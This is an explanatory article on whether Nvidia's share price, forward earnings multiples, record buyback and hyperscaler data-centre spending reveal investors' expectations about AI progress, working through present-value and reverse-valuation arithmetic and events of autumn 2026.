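# Do AI chip valuations, buybacks and data-centre spending signal expectations about AI progress?

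## How an expectation about AI can reach a share price

Market signals of AI progress are prices and company decisions from which people try to infer what investors or managers believe about the future of AI. The most often cited signals involve Nvidia, which leads the market for chips used to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's share price, its price-to-earnings ratio, its share buybacks and its customers' spending on data centres all depend partly on how much people expect to use AI. Economists have long made similar inferences in other areas, such as estimating expected inflation from bond prices.

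It can be hard to infer expectations about AI from a share buyback. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia's board raised the company's buyback authorisation by $150 billion, which Nvidia (2026) described as the largest such increase in history. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the move reflected confidence in the long-term opportunity. Two outside observers disagreed about what it meant, according to CNA's *Nvidia sets biggest-ever buyback plan as AI chip competition weighs on stock*. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer thought it showed that Nvidia expects demand for its hardware to last. Ben Barringer of the investment manager Quilter Cheviot compared it with Apple's use of repurchases to support its shares as growth slowed.

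Nvidia's shares were also cheap compared with their own past, though published figures differ. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia $150 billion buyback* gives a price of about 24 times expected earnings, against about 20 for the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. LSEG, a financial data company, put Nvidia at about 16.5 times the next twelve months' earnings, the lowest since January 2015, and about a week later NDTV Profit (2026) gave 17 for Nvidia and 19 for the index. The figure of 24 probably uses earnings for the fiscal year already under way, which are much smaller in a company growing this fast. On the twelve-month measure, Nvidia was cheaper than the average large company. The record buyback and the decade-low valuation came in the same week, so people could cite the first as a sign of confidence in AI or the second as a sign of doubt.

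### The basic terms

A company's *market value*, also called market capitalisation, is its share price times its number of shares. Nvidia's was $5.58 trillion on 1 October and $3.64 trillion on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap* (2026).

A *multiple* is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. The *trailing multiple* uses the past twelve months' earnings, and the *forward multiple* uses the earnings analysts forecast for the next twelve, usually the average of their published forecasts (the *consensus forecast*). For example, the S&P 500 closed at 5,973.10 on 7 November 2024, and analysts expected earnings of $269.44 per index unit over the following year, which gives a forward multiple of 22.2 (Butters, 2024, *Highest Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500*). The two multiples differ widely when earnings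 are growing quickly. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock hits decade-low valuation despite strong AI demand and earnings growth* put Nvidia's trailing multiple at about 16 and noted that expected profits could bring its forward multiple below 10.

In a *buyback*, a company purchases its own shares, so each remaining share is a claim on a larger fraction of the profit. A *buyback authorisation* is the board's permission to spend up to a stated sum on buybacks, but the company need not spend it. *Capital spending*, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. The important spenders on AI are the *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Their capital spending on Nvidia's chips is revenue for Nvidia.

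### From capability to profit

A belief about AI affects Nvidia's share price through several steps. Better AI systems attract more customers for AI services, which then need more computing and therefore more chips. Nvidia sells some of those chips and keeps some of the revenue as profit, and investors pay for a share of that profit. Factors other than the quality of the AI can affect every step.

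Improvements in *capability*, meaning what AI systems can do, raise demand for AI services only if customers adopt them. A new capability brings in no revenue until someone pays to use it, and customers may be slow to reorganise their work, or content with the model they already have. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November 2026 with about $50 billion of annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), roughly the same as two months earlier, after a muted response to its newest model, GPT-6.2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). However, one company's revenue does not measure demand as a whole. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, thought customers had probably moved elsewhere, because revenue at the rival developer Anthropic was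 still growing healthily.

Demand for AI computing equals the number of tasks people give to AI times the computing each task takes. Engineers are always trying to reduce the computing per task, and customers can reduce it too by choosing smaller models. Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* (2026) describes investors' worry that OpenAI and Anthropic might cut their spending on computing if more customers switch to less expensive models. Cuts by these two companies would matter a good deal because the leading AI developers account for a significant share of the long-term commitments to buy AI computing.

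Extra demand for AI computing may not benefit Nvidia, because a data centre can fill its racks with processors from AMD or with chips that a cloud company has designed for its own use. Investors were already drawing this distinction between chipmakers in September. Nvidia's shares had risen just over 20% in the year to that point, while AMD's had more than doubled and Intel's had more than tripled, CNA reported. All three rises were consistent with a belief that AI would need vastly more computing. Governments can also block sales. In early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld import approvals, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Now Trades Cheaper Than Toilet Paper Maker as AI Sell-Off Deepens*.

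Profit then depends on margins as well as revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% on the year, and its gross margin was 74.8%, so its gross profit was about $86.6 billion. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter. At the middle of that range, gross profit would be about $93 billion. Revenue would rise by 12% but gross profit by only 7%, even if expectations about AI stayed the same. If competition forces Nvidia to lower its prices, gross profit will be a still smaller share of revenue, and the savings will go to its customers.

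### From profit to price

Investors buy a claim on profits that lie in the future, and a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar today. The *discount rate* is the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing risk. The standard present-value formula sets the price equal to all expected future profits, each divided by one plus the discount rate, compounded for the number of years until the profit arrives:

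Price = E₁ / (1 + r) + E₂ / (1 + r)² + E₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

Here E₁ is the profit investors expect in the first year, E₂ the profit they expect in the second, and r the discount rate. (Strictly, the E terms should be the cash that the company can pay out to its owners. Profit is a convenient stand-in.)

If a company will earn $100 next year and $200 the year after, and then close, its first profit is worth $100 / 1.05, or $95.24, today at a discount rate of 5%. The second is worth $200 / 1.1025, or $181.41, for a total of $276.65. At a rate of 6% the total is $272.34, about 1.6% less. The loss is small because all the profits arrive within two years. A company that earned $100 a year forever would be worth $100 / 0.05, or $2,000, at 5% and $1,667 at 6%, a loss of 17%. A change in the rate therefore has the most effect on shares whose value depends on profits many years away, which usually include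 AI shares.

The discount rate starts from the yield on safe government bonds, with an addition for risk. The ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026. If investors expect inflation of, say, 2.5% a year, the *real interest rate*, or the rate after expected inflation, is about 2.5%. Analysts use a real rate to discount profits forecast in dollars of constant purchasing power, and an ordinary rate if the forecast is in ordinary dollars. A fall in Treasury yields makes the same future cash worth more today, and technology shares that rely on distant growth gain the most, as Chen (2026) points out in *S&P 500 Pulls Back Over 10% From High in Brief Technical Correction*.

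A higher interest rate should therefore lower Nvidia's share price, but in early October it apparently helped the shares. Jim Awad of Clearstead Advisors, which owns Nvidia shares, told NDTV Profit that the company looked like a haven from the damage higher rates could do to the economy, and other investors were moving money into the largest technology companies for much the same reason. This is consistent with the formula, because higher rates threatened most companies' expected profits more than Nvidia's, and investors may have required less extra return for risk from a company they considered safe. As a result, nobody can use a fixed rule to correct Nvidia's share price for interest rates.

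### Demand, capability and timing

People who talk about what the market expects from AI often conflate three expectations: how much demand there will be for AI chips, what AI systems will be able to do, and when each will happen. Nvidia's share price depends directly on expected chip demand and on when the resulting profits are expected to arrive. Expected AI capability affects the price only through its effect on chip demand and the resulting profits.

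Demand for computing can fall even as AI becomes more capable. Suppose that within a year developers release models that do harder work than today's with a third of the computing per task, and customers respond by giving AI twice as many tasks. Total demand for computing, and with it the market for chips, would fall by a third. An investor who foresaw this would sell Nvidia's shares, and a forecaster who read the sale as pessimism about AI would be wrong. If the number of tasks quadrupled instead, demand for computing would rise by a third, and there are good precedents for cheaper technology increasing total use. Which happens depends on how much more customers use AI, so a forecaster can't predict it from capability alone.

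The reverse also happens. Chip sales can grow while models stand still, if more businesses take up the models that already exist.

It is hard to infer from a share price when investors expect profits to arrive, because the formula adds every year's discounted profits into one number. At a discount rate of 5%, a profit of $105 next year and a profit of about $163 in ten years are both worth $100 today, so a high price can reflect moderate profits soon or enormous ones later. To distinguish between them, an analyst has to assume a path for profits, as Tim Arcuri of the bank UBS did in November. Arcuri concluded that Nvidia's price made sense only if growth peaked in 2028 and stopped there, and if operating margins (before interest, tax and depreciation) shrank by about 15 percentage points. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Now Trades Cheaper Than PepsiCo* quotes Arcuri as calling these assumptions "incredibly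 draconian". The 2028 date is about chip sales, whereas AI forecasters use *timeline* to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. An investor could accept all of Arcuri's assumptions and still expect AI to improve rapidly after 2028, on chips that Nvidia's customers had designed for themselves.

The two dates also differ because customers buy computing in advance. Cloud companies and AI developers sign multi-year computing agreements well before the capacity is ready, as Hindustan Times noted, so today's orders reflect their guesses about what they will be able to sell some years from now.

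### What a usable signal needs

For a price to serve as a signal of a belief about AI, it has to move when the belief moves, in a direction the observer knows beforehand. It also has to move less for other reasons, or at least for reasons the observer can measure and subtract. In symbols:

Change in price = b × (change in belief) + everything else

The number b is the combined effect of all the links in the chain. If more capable AI leads to fewer chips, b is negative, and an observer who assumes it is positive will get the direction of the change in belief wrong. Even if the observer has the right sign, the signal may be weak. Suppose changes in belief typically move a share price by 2% in a week and unrelated events move it by 6%. Squaring these moves gives variances of 4 and 36, so belief accounts for 4 parts in 40, or a tenth, of the variance in the price. An observer would learn very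 little about belief from a single week's move.

Nvidia's autumn was an extreme case of a share price moving largely for reasons other than expectations about AI progress. AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls* reports that the shares fell 42%, from $239.24 at the close on 6 October to $138.81 on 4 December. Quarterly revenue had doubled over the year. Between those dates, midterm election results raised doubts about whether local opposition would slow the construction of data centres, Huang resigned over personal conduct and then returned, and on 3 December senators questioned him about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Some of this affects future demand for chips, but hardly any of it bears on what AI will be able to do.

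Comparing Nvidia with similar companies removes some of the noise. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after a report that its quarterly filing would be late, while the Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 6.4%. Nvidia is large enough to help pull such an index down, so the 1.4-point difference probably understates how much of the fall was specific to Nvidia. The rest suggests that something hit the whole industry. The obvious candidate is the news about OpenAI's revenue, since Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5% the same day. Treasury yields fell, which by the present-value formula should have helped all of these shares a little. Anthropic, which sells AI models and buys computing, rose 4.1%.

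## What forward earnings multiples say about expected growth

A forward multiple divides a company's share price by its expected profit per share over the next twelve months, so it depends on what investors expect after that. It is a poor guide to the level of demand.

Suppose analysts expect a chipmaker to earn $5 a share next year and its shares trade at $100, a multiple of 20. New orders then raise expected earnings for next year to $10 a share, with the same growth rate expected after that. Every expected future profit has doubled, so the share price doubles to $200 and the multiple stays at 20, which means the multiple alone doesn't show that demand has doubled.

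### How growth becomes a multiple

The link between growth and the multiple follows from the present-value formula. Let E be next year's expected earnings per share and r the discount rate. Suppose the company pays out a fixed share d of its earnings, and the earnings grow at a rate g every year forever. Then

Price = dE / (1 + r) + dE(1 + g) / (1 + r)² + dE(1 + g)² / (1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g) / (1 + r). If g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the series adds up to dE / (r − g). Dividing both sides by E gives the steady-growth formula:

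Forward multiple = d / (r − g)

At a discount rate of 9%, a company that pays out all its profit and grows 4% a year has a forward earnings multiple of 1 / (0.09 − 0.04), or 20. The multiple does not depend on the level of earnings, which is why the chipmaker's multiple did not change when its orders doubled.

The formula fails for a company growing faster than the discount rate, because the sum would be infinite. Analysts therefore usually assume a few years of fast growth followed by slow growth forever. For example, the same company's earnings might instead grow 10% a year for the four years after the forecast year and 4% a year from then on. For each dollar of next year's earnings, the first five years of profit would be worth $4.67 today and all later profit $19.79, so the multiple would be about 24.5. With 20% growth in those four years, the multiple would be about 34.

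| Discount rate | Growth in the four years after the forecast year | Growth after that | Forward multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4% | 4% | 20.0 |
| 9% | 10% | 4% | 24.5 |
| 9% | 20% | 4% | 33.6 |
| 8% | 4% | 4% | 25.0 |

At a discount rate of 8%, a company that grows 4% every year has a multiple of 25, slightly more than the company with four years of 10% growth has at a discount rate of 9%. Nobody can observe the discount rate investors apply to a single company, and reasonable estimates easily differ by a percentage point, so we can't infer from a multiple of 25 alone whether investors expect a growth boom.

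Multiples also fall as a boom runs its course, even if everyone forecast it correctly and nobody has lost confidence. The company with four years of 20% growth ahead starts at a multiple of 34. A year later, with three such years left, its multiple is 30, and over the next three years it falls to 26, 23 and finally 20.

### Nvidia's multiple since 2023

*NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), an analysis from the data vendor SEC-API.io, gives Nvidia's share price and earnings per share at the end of each fiscal year, in late January. The last column below divides each price by the following year's earnings per share. This is the forward multiple investors would have calculated at the time if they had known those earnings in advance.

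| End of fiscal year | Share price | Trailing multiple | Price divided by the next year's actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $19.54 | 112 | 16 |
| January 2024 | $61.53 | 52 | 21 |
| January 2025 | $120.07 | 41 | 25 |
| January 2026 | $191.13 | 39 | 21 |

(The year that began in January 2026 is not over, so the last figure uses the $9.30 a share that analysts expected in November, as given in *Nvidia Aktienanalyse* (2026), a German stock analysis.)

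The trailing multiple fell by almost two thirds in three years, while the perfect-forecast multiple ended slightly higher than it began. Investors in January 2024 paid 21 times the earnings that actually followed, which looks less exuberant than 52 times past earnings.

Published forward multiples also fell during 2026. Early in the year, with the shares at $188, Trefis' *Nvidia Stock’s Cheap 25x Multiple The Loudest Warning Yet?* put them at about 25 times expected earnings for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. The multiple was 18.4 on 27 August, according to *NVIDIA Corporation*, and about 17 by early October. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, CNA's *Nvidia PE falls to 14-year low* reported a multiple of 12, the lowest since 2012, when Nvidia mostly sold graphics cards for video games. CryptoPotato's *Nvidia Is Firing on All Cylinders* (2026), published about two weeks after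 the November results, gave 10.4. At the 4 December close of $138.81, the shares traded at about 9 times the earnings of $15.75 a share that analysts had forecast for fiscal 2028 shortly before the results.

These figures aren't strictly comparable, again because of the choice of year. On 3 December, at a price of about $151, *Nvidia Aktienanalyse* calculated a multiple of 16 on fiscal 2027 earnings and 10 on fiscal 2028 earnings. Less than two months of fiscal 2027 remained, so the multiple of 16 was nearly a trailing multiple.

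### Why the multiple fell

A good part of the fall in Nvidia's multiple up to October came from analysts raising forecasts that had been far too low. The share price rose 27% between the Trefis article and the record close of $239.24 on 6 October, so the multiple fell from 25 to 17 entirely because expected earnings rose. Some of that rise came from the twelve-month window moving forward into a bigger year, and the rest came from the corrected forecasts. Trefis reported that analysts expected revenue to grow roughly 44% in fiscal 2027, to over $325 billion. Nvidia took in $293.6 billion in the first three quarters and expects $130 billion in the fourth, which would bring the year to about $424 billion, some 30% above the forecast. On the earnings analysts now expect for that year, the multiple early in 2026 would have been 20 rather than 25. The falling multiple was therefore a sign of rising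 expectations, not of fading confidence in AI.

After 6 October, by contrast, the price fell sharply while the forecasts held up. CNA reported on 12 November that analysts had kept their forecasts of strong profit growth, although the shares were down more than 30%. With the fiscal 2028 forecast fixed at $15.75, the multiple fell from about 15 on 6 October to about 9 on 4 December.

A rise in the required return could in principle explain the fall in Nvidia's multiple, but general interest rates can't account for much of it. The S&P 500's forward multiple fell from 22.2 in November 2024 to 19 in early October 2026, according to NDTV Profit. If a higher required return caused the whole decline, the gap between the required return and expected growth widened by about 0.8 of a percentage point, assuming companies pay out all their earnings. The same widening would lower a multiple of 25 to 21.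 For Nvidia's multiple to fall from 15 to 9, its gap would have had to widen by nearly five percentage points in two months.

Bond yields did not fall, and on the most dramatic day they rose. Onmanorama's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia chief executive, igniting tech surge* (2026) reports that short-dated Treasury yields rose by 0.1 percentage points to 4.72% on 23 November, the same day Nvidia's shares rose 31%. Huang's return apparently made investors more willing to take risks, so they sold safe assets to buy technology shares.

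The remaining explanation for the discount is doubt about whether the earnings will last, which is the one Tully (2026) gives in *Jensen Huang’s downfall cut Nvidia’s P/E by a third*. The trailing multiple fell from 30 in early October to 20 on 12 November, and Tully thinks the market was probably right. An executive at one of Nvidia's customers told Tully that Nvidia's best chips were 18 to 24 months ahead of everyone else's, and that the company needed Huang to stay ahead. AMD, Google and Amazon are working on cheaper alternatives. Tully also suspects that Huang had Nvidia invest in its customers and guarantee credit for their data centres to secure sales before those alternatives arrive. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to keep its market share against custom chips. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, largely avoided the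 question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Huang's return partly tests this explanation. City News Service's *Nvidia Surges 31% as Huang Returns, Promises to Be a Better CEO* reported that the shares closed at $165.05 that day, up from $125.53. With the earnings forecast held fixed, the news raised the multiple from 8 to 10.5, so part of the discount concerned Huang. However, the price was still 31% below its October record, and by 4 December the shares had lost two thirds of the day's gain. CNA mentions another large worry, that the building of AI data centres would slow down.

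Doubt about profits can't be completely separated from a higher required return. Investors may expect lower profits from a company under investigation, or may want a higher return for the uncertainty, and either lowers the price. The investigation also bears on the earnings figures themselves. On 4 December Nvidia said that investors could no longer rely on management's conclusions about its financial controls in the last annual report. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026) that the weaknesses in those controls had apparently not led to any misstatement, which removed the bigger risk.

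If a company pays out all its profits and investors discount them at 9% a year, a multiple of 10 fits profits that shrink by 1% a year forever after the forecast year. It also fits profits that halve in the following year and then grow at an ordinary 4% a year. A glut of chips could halve profits even if AI kept improving. If investors require a return of 14% instead, the same multiple fits steady growth of 4%. Analysts can use similar calculations to find a company's breakeven revenue, the yearly revenue it must reach to justify its market value.

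The implied growth rate also depends on how much profit is assumed to reach shareholders as cash. In the October quarter, Nvidia's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, was $43.8 billion, about two thirds of its net income. If only two thirds of profit becomes cash for shareholders, a multiple of 10 at a 9% discount rate implies growth of 2.3% a year instead of a 1% decline. Growth of 2.3% is still very low for a company whose revenue has just doubled.

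### Other chipmakers and peak earnings

Companies that sell into the same AI boom don't have similar forward multiples, which suggests that multiples don't measure confidence in AI. The table gives forward multiples for 27 August 2026, taken from *NVIDIA Corporation*, and the permanent growth rate each implies under the steady-growth formula, assuming a 9% discount rate and full payout.

| Company | Main AI product | Forward multiple | Implied growth per year |
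|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Processors that compete with Nvidia's | 43.3 | 6.7% |
| Broadcom | Custom chips for cloud companies | 22.5 | 4.6% |
| Nvidia | AI processors | 18.4 | 3.6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | 6.5 | −6.4% |

The growth rates are illustrative, since the four companies carry different risks and none will grow at a constant rate. Still, a single belief about AI can't explain both 6.7% and −6.4%. AMD is much smaller than Nvidia, so winning a modest share of Nvidia's market would multiply AMD's profit. Intel had a multiple of 53 on the same date for a different reason. It made a small loss in its last full fiscal year, and almost any share price is a large multiple of very small earnings.

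Nvidia's discount to these rivals grew during the autumn. In early December, *Nvidia Aktienanalyse* put Nvidia at about 10 times 2028 earnings, Broadcom at 17.5 to 20 and AMD at 28 to 33. Nvidia's multiple was therefore 50% to 57% of Broadcom's, down from about 80% in August. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, many months before the other companies' does. But it supports the view that much of the recent fall was specific to Nvidia rather than about AI in general.

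Micron's very low multiple is typical of a cyclical company near the top of its cycle, when profits are unusually high. Memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so their price rises sharply in a shortage and falls sharply once new factories open. For example, a memory maker that normally earns $5 a share, growing 4% a year, is worth $100 a share at a 9% discount rate. Suppose a shortage doubles next year's profit to $10, and everyone knows it will last only a year. The extra $5 is worth $4.59 today, so the share price rises to about $105 and the multiple falls from 20 to 10.5. If the shortage instead quadruples the profit to $20, the multiple falls below 6. If a slump cuts next year's profit to $1, the multiple rises to 96.

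This happened to Micron in 2018 and 2019. After a record year its earnings per share fell from $12.27 to $5.67, according to Trefis, and its multiple rose from about 4 to about 8. Investors who had bought at 4 because it looked cheap lost money. In 2026 Micron's share price had more than tripled by early October, NDTV Profit reported, yet its multiple in August was 6.5. Investors expected much higher profits than before but didn't expect them to last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (2026) mentions a forecast that the price of DRAM, the main type of memory chip, will peak in 2028 and halve by 2030.

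In 2018, Nvidia's shares traded at a reasonable-looking 20 times earnings because cryptocurrency miners' purchases of its graphics chips had raised its profit. The shares then halved within three months, and earnings fell afterwards. In January 2023, by contrast, Nvidia's trailing multiple was 112 because a slump in gaming chips had reduced its profit, and the share price tripled over the next year.

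The main dispute is whether today's profits are another peak. In Trefis's account, optimists point to yearly product upgrades and to CUDA, the Nvidia software that millions of developers depend on, while sceptics answer that gross margins of 70% are abnormal for hardware and bound to attract competitors. The current chip shortage is consistent with both views. Hindustan Times reports that rental prices for older Nvidia chips have climbed back to levels last seen in 2024, which is evidence of real demand, but shortages also occur at cyclical peaks, and customers who fear a shortage tend to order too much.

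### The forecasts in the denominator

A multiple combines a price set by investors with a forecast made by analysts, and the two groups may disagree. They clearly did in November. On the 25th, 59 of 62 analysts rated Nvidia's shares a buy, and their average target price was about $247, more than 60% above the market price a week later. If investors expected only half the earnings that analysts forecast, a published multiple of 10 was a multiple of 20 on investors' own forecasts, and the growth they expected after that would not be unusual. CNA similarly says that a low multiple can reflect doubt that the expected earnings will materialise.

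Research has generally found that analysts' forecasts for a year or more ahead tend to be too optimistic, and that analysts then cut them as the results approach, often to a level that the company narrowly beats. Companies have an incentive to encourage these cuts, because beating the consensus forecast brings good headlines.

Nvidia fits the second pattern but not the first. Before each quarter it publishes its own revenue forecast, known as guidance. In the four quarters to July 2026, its revenue beat the midpoint of this guidance by 5.6%, 4.8%, 4.6% and 5.7%. An analyst who noticed this would have added about 5% to Nvidia's third-quarter guidance of $108 billion, as *NVIDIA Corporation* did in August, forecasting $113.6 billion. But the market expected only about $108.9 billion, barely more than the guidance, according to Fakti.bg. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, 6% above that expectation.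 Nvidia's guidance for the fourth quarter was $130 billion, while analysts had expected $125 billion on average, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia verdoppelt erneut Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

An error of 6% in one quarter hardly affects a multiple, but errors grow the further ahead analysts forecast, as the 30% miss for fiscal 2027 shows. Analysts have already revised their fiscal 2028 forecasts substantially. In August, Nvidia projected sales growth of 70% for that year, while analysts had expected 45%. If margins and the share price stay the same, moving from 45% to 70% lowers a multiple based on that year's earnings by 15%. By 17 November the consensus was 67%, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Nvidia Stock Be in 3 Years?* (2026). That evening Nvidia raised its projection to 75%, citing stronger demand and additional manufacturing capacity.

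Analysts have mostly underestimated Nvidia's earnings, so its true forward multiple has usually been lower than the published one. Assuming that this will continue is risky, because analysts who extrapolate from recent quarters will underestimate earnings while a boom is accelerating and overestimate them when it ends, and investors in a cyclical company care most about the end.

Another problem with the denominator is that some of Nvidia's profit doesn't come from selling chips. Nvidia owns stakes in private companies, and when their estimated value rises, it books the gain as income. These gains came to $23.7 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, about a fifth of net income. Without them, its trailing multiple in August would have been 30.5 instead of 26.5. Several of these investments are in AI companies, including OpenAI, whose valuations depend on hopes about AI. Rising optimism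 about AI could therefore increase Nvidia's reported earnings and make its shares look cheaper on a trailing basis.

### How long growth lasts

Analysts can reach very different valuations from the same facts, depending on how long they assume exceptional profits will last. The Information reported that UBS HOLT, a valuation model that fund managers have used for decades, valued Nvidia at $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion. The model estimates a company's value from its assets, its expected growth and the inflation-adjusted cash return on the money invested in its business. That return was 73% a year for Nvidia, compared with 6% for the average company outside finance.

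In the HOLT model, every company's growth fades and its returns decline to the average. But Nvidia's returns start so far above the average that its advantage is worth a great deal even as it fades, and so far they have kept rising when the model predicted a fall.

In the two-stage calculation, with a 9% discount rate and full payout, a multiple of 25 corresponds to less than two years of 20% growth before growth drops to 4%. A value five times as high, or a multiple of 125, requires about sixteen years of 20% growth. John Talbott, who heads HOLT's coverage of American technology companies, said that clients' main objection is the size of the number. They can enter their own assumptions, for example about slower sales growth or Nvidia's financing of its customers, and get a different value.

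## Working back from a chipmaker's market value to expected AI revenue

In a *reverse valuation*, an analyst takes a company's market value as given, assumes a profit margin, a growth rate and a discount rate, and solves for the revenue that would justify that value. This breakeven revenue is easier to judge than a multiple because anyone can compare it with the company's present sales or the size of its market. HOLT's analysts work in the opposite direction, from assumptions about a company to a price.

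### Damodaran's calculation for Nvidia

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, worked this out for Nvidia in November 2025, shortly after its market value had passed $5 trillion. Damodaran first treats Nvidia as a mature company whose profit grows slowly forever. Its value is then

Value = revenue × net margin × (1 + g) × (1 − g / ROE) / (r − g)

Net margin is the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes, so revenue times net margin is this year's profit, and multiplying that by 1 + g gives next year's. ROE, or return on equity, is yearly profit divided by the money shareholders have tied up in the business. A company with a high ROE can grow while retaining very little of its profit. The share it can pay out is 1 − g / ROE, which is d in the steady-growth formula. As before, r is the discount rate, also called the cost of equity when applied to shares.

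Damodaran assumes growth of 4% a year, about the long-run growth of the American economy in ordinary dollars, and uses Nvidia's actual net margin of 53.01% and its average ROE of 64.44%. The slides for the essay, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, put the discount rate at 9%, one point above the estimate for the average American company, because Nvidia is riskier. To grow 4%, Nvidia must retain 0.04 / 0.6444, or 6.2%, of its profit. The ratio of market value to revenue is therefore

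0.5301 × 1.04 × 0.938 / (0.09 − 0.04) = 10.342

Dividing $5 trillion by 10.342 gives breakeven revenue of about $483 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026.

Nvidia's revenue was far below the breakeven level of $483 billion at the time, so its shareholders would have to wait, and they want a 9% annual return in the meantime. Damodaran assumes that they wait five years and receive 2% of the market value in cash each year. The market value must then grow by the other 7% a year, reaching $5 trillion × 1.07⁵, or about $7 trillion. Breakeven revenue rises in the same proportion, to $678 billion.

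The table shows what happens to these figures if the margin or the discount rate changes and everything else stays the same.

| Assumptions for a market value of $5 trillion | Breakeven revenue with no wait | Breakeven revenue after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Damodaran's inputs | $483 billion | $678 billion |
| Net margin of 40% instead of 53% | $641 billion | $899 billion |
| Discount rate of 8% instead of 9% | $387 billion | $518 billion |

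Investors can pay the same price for Nvidia while expecting different revenue. To justify a $5 trillion valuation, an investor who expects competition to reduce Nvidia's margin to 40% would need to expect $899 billion of revenue. One who expects the margin to hold and accepts an 8% annual return would need to expect only $518 billion. Damodaran calculates that a company with more ordinary economics, such as a well-run discount retailer with a 5% margin and a 10% return on equity, would need $8 trillion or more in revenue to justify the same valuation.

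### Nvidia's revenue since then

By the time Damodaran published the essay, Nvidia's market value had slipped to $4.3 trillion, which required about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of 26% a year. Revenue has since grown much faster than that. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, $96.2 billion in the second and $115.8 billion in the third, putting it on course for about $424 billion over the year, nearly double the year before. Growth of less than 9% a year would then take it to $590 billion by 2030. Some analysts expected Nvidia to get there much sooner. In May, the highest forecasts for fiscal 2028 were $710 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue* (2026). Nvidia's margin also held up, with net income at 56% of revenue in the October quarter.

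Yet Nvidia's market value on 4 December 2026 was only about $3.35 trillion. Using Damodaran's inputs and assuming Nvidia reaches the required revenue immediately, justifying that value takes annual revenue of about $324 billion, roughly a quarter less than Nvidia will probably take in this year. The price would be fair if sales were about to fall by a quarter and then grow 4% a year, or if sales held steady and the net margin dropped to about 40%. Someone who predicted in November 2025 that Nvidia would grow much faster than its price required would have been right but still lost money on the shares, because investors became more doubtful about how long the profits would last.

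Damodaran's own record shows how hard it is to choose the inputs. The Irish Times (2023) reported in July that Damodaran, who had owned Nvidia shares since 2018, valued them at about $240 when they traded at $420. His valuation already assumed a very optimistic future in which revenue grew tenfold. IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) gives Nvidia's 2023 revenue as $27 billion, and the company's revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2027 was more than ten times that.

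### Possible, plausible and probable

Damodaran asks whether a breakeven revenue is possible, plausible and probable. It is impossible if it exceeds the whole market for the company's products. It is implausible if it conflicts with ordinary business economics, as when a company with a gross margin barely above 40% would need a net margin of 40%. To judge whether it is probable, the investor has to weigh growth, margins and reinvestment together. Damodaran thought the $590 billion for Nvidia was possible and plausible but doubted that it was probable, because competition would put pressure on growth and margins. Tesla, with a net margin of 5.31%, needed more than $2.2 trillion, which was close to impossible even with robots and self-driving cars included.

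Judging whether a revenue figure is possible requires an estimate of the total market, which companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, reported that Anthropic told investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion, nearly the size of the American economy. Almost any valuation would seem possible with a market that large. Independent estimates can be too low. In July 2024 Damodaran told Fortune (2024) that AI chips alone were not a $1 trillion market and that AI as a whole was worth perhaps $2 trillion or $3 trillion.

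Damodaran also argues that investors in each AI company may have a plausible story in which it wins a large share of a huge new market, but that these shares can add up to more than the whole market. He calls this the *big market delusion* and has found it in the dot-com boom, cannabis stocks and online advertising. In November 2025, investors valued ownership of large language models at $1.5 trillion or more, while the models' combined revenue was below $100 billion.

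In the August 2026 slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran takes $5 trillion as a conservative total for the market value of companies selling AI products and services, and assumes an operating margin of 20%. To justify that value, the companies would need combined annual revenue of $5 trillion if the market takes ten years to mature, and more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. Anthropic alone, at the $2 trillion valuation then rumoured for its stock-market listing, would need annual revenue of close to $1.2 trillion within ten years.

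These valuations are justified only if the total market is big enough, even though the winners are uncertain and each company's price reflects only a chance of success. This is because expected revenues add up. If ten companies each have a one-in-ten chance of capturing a $1 trillion market, each has expected revenue of $100 billion, and the total is still $1 trillion.

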